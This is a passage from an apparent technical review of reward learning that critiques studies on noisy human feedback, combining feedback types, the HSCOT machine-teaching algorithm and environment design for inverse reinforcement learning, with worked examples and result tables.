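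Real mistakes are not purely random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped when the person was short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were overly optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

Noise also changes which type of feedback is most informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly rational, but comparisons gave more when people were very noisy, even with the same β for both. If only two of 100 possible routes help to distinguish between the rewards the learner is considering, someone who demonstrates almost at random picks one of those two about 2% of the time. A comparison can show the person both routes straight away.

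Reward learning commonly starts with demonstrations and then fine-tunes with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues' results support that order, but Ghosal and colleagues show that it is not always best.

In a user study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrating would be difficult. Estimating β from a person's feedback on four of the rewards improved learning of the fifth from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose between the two types of feedback. The study is evidence that β should differ between types of feedback, but the size of the benefit partly reflects the awkward controls. The method also requires feedback on a reward that the researchers have specified, which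 may be difficult to get outside a laboratory.

### Learning from several types at once

If different types of feedback leave different things open, combining them should help. The experiments partly support this.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, driving tasks and a robot arm. The six types were comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions that assign a score to a group of similar situations, and preferences between two such groups. Each dataset contained 10,000 pieces of feedback, mostly about trajectory segments of up to 50 steps.

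No type of feedback was best everywhere. The two kinds of feedback about groups of situations generally led to the highest scores, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Comparisons still worked relatively well with less feedback. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Larian and colleagues' budget study, because Metz and colleagues' learner treated each demonstration as a single comparison with random behaviour, so it couldn't benefit from the many inequalities that a demonstration can provide.

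Metz and colleagues combined feedback types by training a separate reward model for each and averaging their predictions. In one task the average did as well as the best single type, but in another it did no better than a typical single type.

They also found that, in a task with a simulated humanoid, demonstrations led to nearly expert performance even though the learned reward correlated poorly with the true one. Since the robot trained and performed in the same environment, this result doesn't show that such a reward would work elsewhere.

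*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward from all the feedback instead of averaging several rewards. A neural network predicts the reward for each situation and how uncertain that prediction is. Each type of feedback has its own probability formula, similar to those above, and training adjusts the network to make all the feedback likely. In the formula for stops, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up, so a stop compares the robot's behaviour with an expert's instead of with standing still.

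Maps of the learned rewards show how the types of feedback complement each other. Demonstrations made the learner confident about rewards along the expert's path but left it uncertain about much of the grid. Comparisons provided information about more of the grid, but sometimes led the learner to overestimate the reward of cells that the robot merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the areas to avoid.

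Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grids and three control tasks with simulated feedback. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. In the main test, the amount of each type of feedback was fixed. The grids used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, so the learner with all four types had far more feedback than the others. A second test gave every learner the same total, 256 pieces for the lunar lander and 64 for everything else.

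| Environment | Best single type, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single type, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Double pendulum | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 |
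| Balancing a pole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

Using all four types was clearly best in the grids when the amount of each type was fixed, but this advantage disappeared when the total amount of feedback was equal. Part of the benefit in the main test therefore came from having more feedback. With equal totals, comparisons alone were clearly better than the full mixture in the trap grid, while the difference in the sparse-reward grid could be due to chance, since the standard errors there were above 10 points. Pairs of types did better than the full mixture, with demonstrations and ratings together scoring 99.1 in the cliff grid and 88.2 in the sparse-reward grid.

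Learning a single reward seems better than averaging separately trained ones. In the cliff grid, averaging scored 54.9, compared with 100 for the joint method.

Baur and colleagues then made one type of feedback much less reliable than the learner assumed. For example, comparisons came from a person with β = 0.01 while the learner assumed β = 5. In the grids, a learner with all four types kept at least 90% of its usual score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. Learners that relied on one unreliable type usually lost much more. Unreliable demonstrations, however, reduced the score of the learner with all four types to between 38% and 77% of its usual level. Each grid had only one demonstration and 384 other pieces of feedback, so a single bad demonstration can outweigh a large amount of good feedback if the learner trusts it too much.

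In the last set of tests, Baur and colleagues kept each learned reward fixed, changed the environment's dynamics and trained a new policy. In two of the grids, the robot took a random action up to 80% of the time. They also altered the proportions of the double pendulum and made gravity and wind stronger for the lunar lander.

In the grids and the pendulum task, rewards learned from all four types of feedback lost less performance than rewards learned from one type, and less than a policy that copied the expert. In the lunar lander task, the combined reward did better than the copying policy, but a reward learned from demonstrations alone did better still. These results suggest that varied feedback can make a reward more robust to changes in how a robot moves. They are weaker evidence about new layouts, because the grids kept the same cells, goals and hazards. The learned rewards in the grids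 also depended only on the state, which makes a reward more likely to keep working when the dynamics change, whatever feedback it was learned from.

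## Choosing environments and feedback together

SCOT picks demonstrations in a single environment, which may not be enough for a robot that will work in others. Larian and colleagues extend it to a teacher who also picks the environments and can use comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as well as demonstrations. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), appeared in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2026.

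### The teacher's problem

The training environments share features and true weights w*. The teacher knows w* and the dynamics of these environments, though not of the held-out ones, so it can work out in advance which constraints any piece of feedback would give the learner.

Each piece of feedback, or query, belongs to one environment and has one type. For example, a query might tell the learner that one trajectory in environment 12 is better than another. The teacher looks for the set of queries D that solves:

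minimise (number of environments in D, number of queries in D)
subject to Regret(ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D)

Here ŵ is the reward the learner infers from D, and the regret is an average over the training environments. The number of queries matters only between options with the same number of environments, so two environments with 50 queries count as less effort than three environments with three queries.

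This order makes sense when an environment takes a lot of work to set up, such as when someone has to move a robot to another building. It makes less sense in simulation, where creating a new layout takes almost no work and the main constraint is the person's time.

The tolerance ε applies to the training environments because the teacher cannot calculate regret in environments it has never seen. Larian and colleagues compare this with ordinary machine learning, which minimises error on training data and relies on new data coming from the same distribution.

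### How HSCOT works

HSCOT never calculates the regret. Instead, it requires the feedback to include every constraint that the candidate queries in the training environments can supply. It has three steps:

1. Build the universe of constraints. The teacher lists the candidate queries in each training environment and the feature differences that each query would reveal. It pools these differences and drops duplicates, so that each direction appears once.
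2. Choose the environments. The teacher picks the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, and repeats this until the chosen environments contain the whole universe between them.
3. Choose the feedback. Looking only at the chosen environments, the teacher picks the query that adds the most uncovered constraints, and repeats this until the queries cover the whole universe.

A small example shows how the steps fit together. Three environments, X, Y and Z, can supply six constraints:

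| Environment | Constraints | Available queries |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A demonstration covering 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Y | 1, 3, 5 | A demonstration covering 1 and 5, and a comparison covering 3 |
| Z | 2, 4, 6 | A demonstration covering 2 and 6, and a comparison covering 4 |

In step 2, X adds four constraints while Y and Z would each add three, so the teacher starts with X. Only constraints 5 and 6 are left. Y has one and Z has the other, so the teacher chooses all three environments. Y and Z alone would have been enough, because together they contain all six constraints.

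In step 3, the teacher picks the demonstration in X, which covers four constraints, and then the demonstrations in Y and Z to cover the remaining two. This takes three queries in three environments. Using only Y and Z would take four queries, but that solution is better under the problem as stated because it uses one fewer environment.

Step 3 sometimes corrects a mistake in step 2. Suppose teaching constraints 1 to 4 in X took two demonstrations, each covering two constraints, while one demonstration in Y covered 1, 3 and 5 and one in Z covered 2, 4 and 6. The teacher would still select X in step 2, but in step 3 it would pick the demonstrations in Y and Z and give no feedback in X.

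Greedy selection can use more sets than necessary for the same reason as in SCOT. For a few dozen environments, a standard integer programming solver could often find the smallest collection instead.

Another weakness is that step 2 ignores how many queries an environment will need. Two environments may contain the same constraints, but one might need only a single demonstration to reveal them all, while the other needs ten comparisons. HSCOT treats the two as equally good.

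Larian and colleagues describe the feedback as "low-cost", but their cost function counts every query as one, whatever its type. Since a demonstration usually reveals several constraints and a comparison reveals only one, a teacher that can use both will tend to choose demonstrations. Dividing the number of new constraints by the time a query takes would be a simple improvement.

### The experiments

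Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two sets of 50 simulated environments. The GridWorld environments are 6-by-6 grids that share the same reward weights but differ in layout and transitions. In LavaMiniGrid, the robot has to reach a goal without stepping on lava, and the reward has four features:

| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | −1 |
| On lava | −8 |
| Next to lava | −2 |
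| Cost per step | −0.05 |

The teacher could use 40 of the 50 environments, and the other 10 were held out for testing. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times, with new environments, a new split and new feedback each time. The baseline, uniform teaching, used as many queries as HSCOT but drew them at random across the training environments.

Both teachers taught the same max-margin IRL learner, which looks for weights that make the preferred behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Brown and Niekum's guarantee for SCOT covers Bayesian IRL, policy matching and maximum likelihood IRL, but not max-margin IRL. Max-margin IRL should still suit a teacher like HSCOT, because a wide margin keeps the weights away from the edge of the feasible region, where a bad policy can tie with the best one. However, a low regret then shows only that one well-placed set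 of weights works, and other weights in the region might do worse.

In GridWorld, HSCOT's learner had zero regret in the held-out environments with each of the four feedback types, and in LavaMiniGrid its regret was close to zero. Uniform teaching led to higher regret in every case. Larian and colleagues show regret for uniform teaching only in bar charts, whose scales run to 30 in GridWorld and 2 in LavaMiniGrid, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

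The baseline's results also show that the value of a feedback type depends on the query selection method. In LavaMiniGrid, random stops worked better than random comparisons, although stops had left the largest feasible region in the study of limited budgets. Larian and colleagues explain that stops tend to happen just before the robot enters lava, so they concern the most important weight. Two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

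Another test combined demonstrations with one other type of feedback. HSCOT reached near-zero regret with every combination, but it had already done so with demonstrations alone, so the test cannot show whether mixing feedback types helps. A better test would combine types that do poorly by themselves.

### Why stops left some regret

The appendix contains maps of the 50 LavaMiniGrid layouts, with the regret for each. Mean regret over all 50 was zero with demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, but 0.188 with stops. The regret with stops was spread over many layouts, including several that were available for training.

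HSCOT had covered every constraint available from the candidate stops, so more stops from the same list would not have helped. A stop shows that continuing with a plan is worse than standing still. It does not rank two routes that are both better than standing still, so a learner can satisfy the constraints from all the stops and still choose the worse route.

Demonstrations do not have this problem. If the candidate demonstrations include every state, full coverage restricts the learner to reward weights that make the expert's policy optimal in every training environment. The learner then has zero regret in those environments, apart from ties at the edge of the region of allowed weights.

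The teacher's problem requires low regret in the training environments, and the results with stops therefore show that covering all the constraints does not guarantee a solution. Because the teacher knows the true weights and the dynamics, it could simulate the learner to check for remaining regret. It could then add a different type of feedback in the training environments where regret remains.

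### How many environments and queries the teacher used

The table shows the average number of environments in which each teacher gave feedback.

| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

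HSCOT always used fewer environments than uniform teaching, but usually only about one fewer. The difference was largest for stops in LavaMiniGrid and negligible for corrections there. Uniform teaching is not designed to minimise the number of environments, so it is an easy baseline to beat on this measure.

Larian and colleagues do not report how many queries the teachers used, but the baseline's figures allow a rough estimate. If each query comes from a random one of the 40 training environments, n queries reach an average of

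40 × (1 − (39/40)ⁿ)

different environments. An average of 5.2 environments corresponds to about 5.5 queries, and an average of 15.0 to about 19. The other six averages correspond to between 7 and 9 queries. HSCOT had the same budgets, so it gave only 1.1 to 1.6 queries per environment.

The teacher therefore moved to a new environment for almost every query. This is no problem in simulation, but it would be a slow way to teach a physical robot. It also means the experiments hardly tested the case the cost was designed for, in which a teacher uses one fewer environment by giving much more feedback in the others.

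The budgets were very small, which may have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Plotting regret against the number of queries would show how many random queries are needed to match HSCOT. Careful selection would save some time if random querying needed 20 demonstrations instead of six, and may be essential if it needed 500.

### Redundant constraints

SCOT removes redundant half-spaces before choosing demonstrations. When describing HSCOT, Larian and colleagues mention only the removal of duplicates (constraints that point in exactly the same direction). They mention discarding constraints implied by the others only when explaining how they drew the feasible regions of small grids in the appendix.

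The difference matters, as three of the earlier environments with road and mud show. Suppose that the teacher can rank all the routes in each one:

| Environment | Routes | What the rankings show |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 road, 5 road or 2 mud | Road has a negative weight, and mud is at least 2 times and at least 2.5 times as bad |
| C | 8 road or 3 mud | Mud is at least 2.67 times as bad as road |
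| D | 10 road or 3 mud | Mud is at most 3.33 times as bad as road |

There are five distinct constraints. If HSCOT removes only duplicates, it starts with A, which has three of them, and then adds C and D to get the other two.

But A is unnecessary. If r and m are the weights for road and mud, C gives 8r ≥ 3m and D gives 3m ≥ 10r. Together these imply 8r ≥ 10r, so r cannot be positive. Given this, the lower bound of 2.67 also implies the bounds of 2 and 2.5. C and D are therefore enough, although the greedy teacher chose A first.

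SCOT's linear programming check would prevent this mistake. A teacher with several environments can apply the check to the pooled constraints before step 2. In this example, that would leave only the constraints from C and D.

The estimated budgets suggest that the experiments did include such a step. Each comparison gives one constraint, so a teacher that covers the universe with about eight comparisons must have only about eight constraints to cover. Random pairs of trajectories from 40 different layouts would almost certainly give constraints in many more than eight directions. The researchers most likely removed the implied constraints as well as the duplicates. If so, the written algorithm leaves out an important step, and someone who implemented it as described would probably need many more environments and queries.

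### Constraint coverage as a measure

Larian and colleagues also report constraint coverage, the share of the universe that the chosen feedback covers:

coverage(D) = |U(D)| / |U|

where U is the universe and U(D) is the set of constraints in it that the feedback D supplies. HSCOT reached complete coverage with every type of feedback, while uniform teaching covered only a small fraction.

HSCOT's score was guaranteed because the algorithm runs until coverage is complete. The score confirms that the program worked but does not measure how good the learned reward is. The held-out regret is the independent evidence of that, since HSCOT does not use the held-out environments or calculate regret.

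Larian and colleagues use coverage as a proxy for how much the feasible region has shrunk, but higher coverage doesn't always mean a smaller region. In the road and mud example, the rankings in A cover three of the five constraints, or 60%, but put no upper limit on the penalty for mud. The rankings in C and D cover only 40%, yet they leave the smallest region the five constraints allow.

Removing redundant constraints first would fix this, because A would then score 0%, and C and D together would score 100%. But it would also give no credit for a constraint slightly weaker than one of those kept. For example, another environment with a choice between 21 cells of road and 8 of mud shows that mud is at least 2.63 times as bad as road. This would add nothing to the score, even though it is nearly as informative as C's bound of 2.67. Uniform teaching's low coverage may therefore understate how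 much its learner knew.

Coverage is also a poor way to compare types of feedback. The paper defines the universe as containing the constraints from every type, but stops cannot supply all the constraints that comparisons can. HSCOT could reach complete coverage from stops alone only if the universe in that test was limited to constraints that stops can supply. Complete coverage therefore referred to different sets of constraints for different feedback types, and with stops it still left some regret.

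The fraction of possible weights that remain feasible would be a more direct measure. It is fairly easy to estimate by sampling when there are only four features, as in LavaMiniGrid, but it has its own problems with ties and with large numbers of features.

### How much environment selection contributed

HSCOT differs from uniform teaching in both how it chooses environments and how it chooses feedback. Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing environments strategically is critical, but they tested only two of the four possible combinations:

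| | Random feedback | Greedy feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | Uniform teaching | Not tested |
| Greedily chosen environments | Not tested | HSCOT |

The improvement in regret could therefore come mostly from choosing better feedback. Skipping step 2 and letting the teacher choose queries greedily from all 40 environments would test this. This teacher would also continue until it had covered the whole universe, so its learner would have the same feasible region as HSCOT's and should have about the same regret. Compared with this teacher, step 2 could reduce the number of environments but could hardly reduce the regret.

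The choice of environments could affect regret much more if the teacher had fewer environments than a full cover requires. For example, researchers could allow only two environments, choose them either greedily or at random, and give the best available feedback in both environments. The difference in held-out regret between greedy and random selection would show how much the choice of environments contributed. Repeating this with one environment, three and so on would show when adding another stops being worthwhile.

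Such a test could also check whether one environment is enough. Larian and colleagues argue that it is not, because each environment contains only part of the constraint universe. One environment therefore cannot reveal every constraint, but it might still reveal enough for the robot to act optimally in the held-out environments. In LavaMiniGrid, the robot might learn most of what it needs from a single layout with a well-placed lava lake. The experiments did not include a teacher that gives careful feedback in only one environment.

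The results show that a small, carefully chosen set of queries can teach a reward that works in new layouts from the same generator, and that the same number of random queries usually cannot. The separate contribution of environment selection remains unclear.

### Larger environments

HSCOT has to list the constraints before it can cover them, and the length of the list depends heavily on the type of feedback. Demonstrations produce a manageable list. A 6-by-6 grid with four actions and one exit has 35 states where the robot can act, each with three alternatives to the best action. If there are no ties, this gives 105 constraints per environment, or 4,200 for 40 environments, and the teacher only has to solve one planning problem in each environment.

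Comparisons are much harder to list. From a single starting cell, there are about a million sequences of ten actions, which form about 550 billion pairs. The teacher has to sample from these, so HSCOT can cover only the constraints in the sample. If the sampled trajectories seldom touch lava, the universe may contain little information about lava, and complete coverage will not reveal the gap. Larian and colleagues do not report how many candidate queries they generated, so it is hard to tell how thorough the sampling was or how much more computation larger environments would need.

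They name continuous domains as an important direction for future work. Most robots move through a continuous space, where nobody can list every state. Brown and Niekum suggest approximating the constraints for SCOT by sampling starting states and generating the expert's trajectories from them. SCOT would still finish, because it would only have to cover the constraints from those trajectories. The same idea could work for HSCOT, but the sample might miss the constraints that matter most.

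HSCOT would need a different way to measure what each query adds if the learner used a neural network for its reward. The network that Baur and colleagues use can learn from several types of feedback in continuous control tasks, but its reward is not a weighted sum of known features. A preference between two trajectories therefore does not give a linear constraint on a short list of weights.

The test environments were also deterministic, which makes feedback easier to plan. When actions have random outcomes, a demonstration may not pass through the states the teacher intended. The teacher might then have to wait for a suitable trajectory or use another query to cover the missed states.

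Stops and corrections can be hard to plan even without randomness, because they respond to what the robot has done. HSCOT selects them from a list of possible trajectories, as if the teacher could decide which mistake the robot makes. A person supervising a real robot would have to wait for that mistake or make the robot act it out.

### Teachers who make mistakes

Larian and colleagues also leave noisy human feedback for future work. HSCOT assumes the teacher makes no errors. Its efficiency makes it particularly sensitive to mistakes, because once a query has covered a constraint, the algorithm does not choose another query to check it.

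If a person answers eight comparisons and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of answering all eight correctly is 43%.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of getting all eight comparisons right to 80%, if the mistakes are independent, but the person would have to answer 24 questions. HSCOT could do this by requiring several queries for every constraint, ideally from different environments in case something about one layout misleads people. However, using different environments would work against the goal of using as few as possible.

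The error rate would probably vary between queries, because the most informative choices are often between options with similar returns. In environment C, the two routes have true returns of −8 and −9. Under the choice model that Larian and colleagues use, a person with a rationality coefficient of 1 would pick the worse route 27% of the time. A choice between 4 cells of road and 3 of mud has returns of −4 and −9, and the same person would get it wrong less than 1% of the time. But the correct answer to that easier question shows only that mud is at least 1.33 times as bad as road. A teacher working with real people would have to balance how informative an answer could be against how likely it is to be right, which HSCOT does not do.

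## Choosing environments when the reward is unknown

HSCOT needs the true reward weights before it can choose anything. When these are unknown, the learner has to choose the environments itself. In each round it picks an environment, an expert demonstrates the task there, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward. Because it picks before seeing the demonstration, it can base its choice only on its remaining uncertainty about the reward.

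This approach suits cases where environments are easier to obtain than demonstrations. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator's time for every demonstration. HSCOT suits the opposite case, since it uses any amount of extra feedback to avoid adding another environment.

The learner could look for the environment that will rule out the most rewards, the one where its mistakes would cost the most, or the one where the expert's behaviour depends most on what it doesn't know. A small example shows that these can all be different. Suppose the learner knows that a cell of road costs 1, and that a cell of mud costs somewhere between 1 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its estimate is 3. It can ask for a demonstration in one of three environments:

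| Environment | Routes | Cost of mud at which the two routes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| E | 3 road or 1 mud | 3 |
| F | 40 road or 20 mud | 2 |
| G | 10 road or 4 mud | 2.5 |

### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

Amin and Singh, whose omnipotent experimenter could set any dynamics, also describe a greedy rule for a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of environments. For each environment, the rule considers every policy the expert might follow and finds the one that would remove the smallest volume from the feasible region. It then picks the environment where this worst case is best:

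max over E of min over π of [ vol(K) − vol(K ∩ K(E, π)) ]

K is the current feasible region and K(E, π) is the set of rewards that make policy π optimal in environment E. The minimum runs over all policies that are optimal for at least one reward in K. If some rewards are more plausible than others, the learner can measure a set of rewards by its probability instead of its volume.

In the example, the rule picks E because either route would eliminate half of the possible costs. In F, an expert who takes the road eliminates only costs below 2, a quarter of the range.

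The greedy rule has a guarantee based on the same argument as the one for set cover. If the best strategy can always remove a volume of at least OPT with n environments, the greedy rule removes at least OPT − ε with n · ln(OPT/ε) environments. For example, if the total volume is 1 and the best strategy uses 5 environments, the greedy rule needs at most 24 to remove a volume within 0.01 of what the best strategy removes.

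That is a weak guarantee when there are many unknowns. In a grid of 100 cells, halving the range of possible rewards for just 10 of them removes 99.9% of the volume, but the learner still knows nothing about the other 90. Halving the range for every cell leaves a volume of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Getting within that volume of the best strategy could take 69 times as many environments as that strategy uses.

Amin and Singh tested the rule on the 10-by-10 mazes described earlier, where the rewarding cells were worth 10 or 1 and even the best single-maze method left an error of more than 5. Checking every possible maze would have taken too long, so in each round the learner drew 10 random mazes, estimated the volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards, and chose the best maze.

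After 25 mazes, the error in the worst cell was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The difference matters because a learner with an error of 0.97 could miss a cell worth 1 altogether.

Most of the improvement over a single maze came from using more mazes, since randomly chosen ones reduced the error from above 5 to about 1. Choosing them carefully removed almost three quarters of the remaining error. These figures are for a learner that sees the expert's complete policy in every maze, which is much more than a person could demonstrate.

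### Looking for costly mistakes

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the learner's current estimate should do worst. Their learner assigns a probability to each possible reward. The Bayesian regret of a policy π in environment T is the return it would lose on average:

BR(T, π) = E[ V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ]

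V*(R, T) is the highest possible return under reward R, V(π, R, T) is the return of π, and the average is over the learner's probabilities for R. In each environment, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one that is optimal for the average reward. The learner picks the environment where even this policy has a high regret:

max over T of min over π of BR(T, π)

In the example, this rule picks F. The learner estimates the cost of mud at 3, so in F it would take the 40 cells of road. If the true cost is 1, that route costs 20 more than the mud. Averaged over all possible costs, the regret is 2.5 in F and 0.5 in E, where the routes are short.

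With this rule, unlike the volume rule, the learner doesn't waste demonstrations on parts of the reward that never affect what it should do. However, the rule measures how much reward the learner could lose because of its uncertainty, not how much a demonstration would reduce that uncertainty. For example, there is a 75% chance that the expert in F takes the road, and the learner would then still have a range of 2 to 5.

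Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest Bayesian regret falls to zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every available environment. Bayesian regret is an average of losses, and since no loss can be negative, the average is zero only if every loss is zero. The result requires the true reward to be among those the learner still considers possible.

The first of their two algorithms, ED-BIRL, combines this rule with Bayesian IRL. They tried it on a maze with three goals worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could move the walls but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had found all the goals and the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. In another layout, the learner had still not found all three goals after eight random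 mazes, because the shortest route kept leading to the same one. These are individual examples, not averages over many mazes.

### Results on simulated robots

ED-BIRL is too slow for large problems, so Kleine Buening and colleagues developed ED-AIRL, which is based on adversarial IRL. Adversarial IRL gives a single reward instead of a probability distribution over rewards, so ED-AIRL learns a separate reward from each environment and treats them all as equally likely. It also learns a joint reward from all the environments, with a separate shaping term for each environment. The next environment is the one where a policy trained on the joint reward does worst according to the separate rewards.

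This is a rough substitute for real probabilities. Each separate reward has all the ambiguity of coming from a single environment, so the rewards may disagree about things the joint reward has already settled.

The tests used a continuous maze and four simulated robots that had to move forwards. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. The maze environments had different walls, and the robot environments differed in gravity or body features. Every method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL and a version that chose environments at random spread theirs over 5 environments for each robot and 10 for the maze. The table gives average scores in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

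| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| Adversarial IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| Adversarial IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| Copying the expert, one environment | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

Random environments did slightly better than chosen ones in Hopper and HalfCheetah, and worse in the other three tasks. No difference was larger than about 1.5 standard errors, so the experiment does not clearly show that choosing the environments helped. There is stronger evidence that several environments are better than one, at least in Hopper, where both methods that used several scored far above the 34 for a single environment.

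In Swimmer, copying the expert worked best by a wide margin, because the expert's movements worked whatever the gravity or body shape. In Ant, all three learned rewards led to worse behaviour than acting at random. Adversarial IRL was already known to fail in the standard version of that task, and choosing better environments cannot make up for an inference method that doesn't work.

The rewards learned for the maze show more clearly how using several environments can help. The agent had to collect three targets in any order. In the original maze, the expert always went right, middle, left, and the reward learned from that maze alone penalised any other order. If a wall blocked the target on the right, this reward discouraged the agent from collecting the other two. More demonstrations in the original maze hardly helped, but the reward ED-AIRL learned from several environments did not favour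 any order.

ED-AIRL was also slow. The number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds with a simulated robot took between half a day and a day on one machine.

### Looking for the most information

Villin and Dimitrakakis later returned to the problem with four other researchers. They assume an entropy-regularised expert and a reward that is linear in known features. The learner knows the expert's consistency, η, which is 1/λ in the earlier notation.

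Their rule looks for environments where a small change in the reward would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. They measure this by the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the reward weights. When actions have predictable outcomes, the curvature in a direction v is

η · Var( v · Φ(ξ) )

where Φ(ξ) stands for the feature counts of a trajectory and the variance is over the trajectories the expert might take. The curvature is high if the expert often takes each of several routes and these routes differ a lot in the feature of interest. It is zero for changes that have no effect on behaviour, such as reward shaping or a different reward for a cell the expert can't reach. Zero curvature therefore marks structural ambiguity.

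In the example, suppose η is 1 and the penalty for mud is 3, as the learner estimates. In G, the expert takes the road 88% of the time and the mud 12% of the time. The routes differ by 4 cells of mud, so the variance is 0.88 × 0.12 × 16, or about 1.7. In E, the expert takes each route half the time, but the routes differ by only one cell of mud. In F, the mud route is worse by 20, so the expert almost never takes it.

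| Environment | Range ruled out in the worst case | Expected regret | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | **50%** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| F | 25% | **2.5** | Almost 0 |
| G | 37.5% | 1.1 | **1.7** |

The curvature depends on the current estimate, which may be wrong. If the true penalty for mud were 1.9, the two routes in F would differ by only 2, and the curvature would be about 42. F would then be by far the most informative environment, but a learner that estimated the penalty at 3 would not recognise this. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up phase in which the learner goes through all the available environments in turn.

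In the active phase that follows, the learner compares what each environment P could reveal with what it already knows:

g(P) = max over v of (v · H_P v) / (v · H v)

H_P is the matrix of curvatures for P, and H is the sum of these matrices for all the rounds so far. Suppose the learner has collected 20 units of information about mud and 1 about water. An environment that offers 5 more units about mud scores 0.25, and one that offers 2 units about water scores 2. The learner picks the second, even though it offers less information in total. (In the experiments, the learner used a variant of this score that takes every direction into account and not only the best one.)

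Villin and colleagues also prove that, after the warm-up, the regret in environment P is at most g(P) multiplied by a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment with the most left to reveal is therefore also the one where the learner's guarantee is weakest. This connects their rule to the search for mistakes that cause high regret, but their rule needs much less computation. In round 50 with 100 environments, the 2024 method has to solve on the order of 5,000 planning problems to choose the next environment, while the new rule reuses policies the learner has already computed. However, the new rule has only been worked out for small environments with known dynamics, whereas ED-AIRL needs only simulators.

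### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose the learner runs n rounds with m demonstrations in each. According to the first of the two main theorems, the regret in every available environment is then at most of the order of

d* · d / (n · m)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments can reveal between them, and d* is a related number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound.

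The number of environments does not appear in this formula. If the learner took the environments in turn, the corresponding bound would contain the number of environments in place of d. With 1,000 environments and 20 directions, that bound would be 50 times as large. Active selection avoids this because every informative demonstration reduces the learner's uncertainty in some direction, and with only d directions, there can't be many large reductions.

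However, the warm-up has to go through every environment, so its length does depend on how many there are. The theorem also requires a warm-up far longer than any real one. With the settings from the experiments (100 steps per demonstration and an η of 20), the formula gives more than four million rounds, even on the most favourable assumptions about the other quantities, while the experiments had 100 rounds. The theorem helps to explain why the rule works, but it does not cover the cases Villin and colleagues tested.

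Their second theorem deals with environments outside the available set. It adds another term to the bound, of the order of

g⊥(P) · B²

where B is the largest size the weights can have. The factor g⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. This part of the error does not shrink with more demonstrations, just as no feedback from environment A could show what water is worth. Only a better set of environments would help.

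The guarantees also extend to experts who are slightly mistaken about the task, or whose η differs slightly from the one the learner assumes. The extra regret is then proportional to the expert's own, so the learned reward does about as well as the expert. But these errors must be very small. With the settings from the experiments, an error of 0.001% in η could already be too large. The theory does not cover perfect experts, like those that Larian and colleagues assume. A learner can approximate them with a high η, but this makes the constants in the bounds even larger.

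### How well it works on unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose from 10 sets of dynamics and received 100 demonstrations, one per round. The researchers measured its worst loss on 1,000 unseen dynamics. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, they aimed for dynamics that differed from one another by similar amounts. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some dynamics were much more unusual than others. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

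| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
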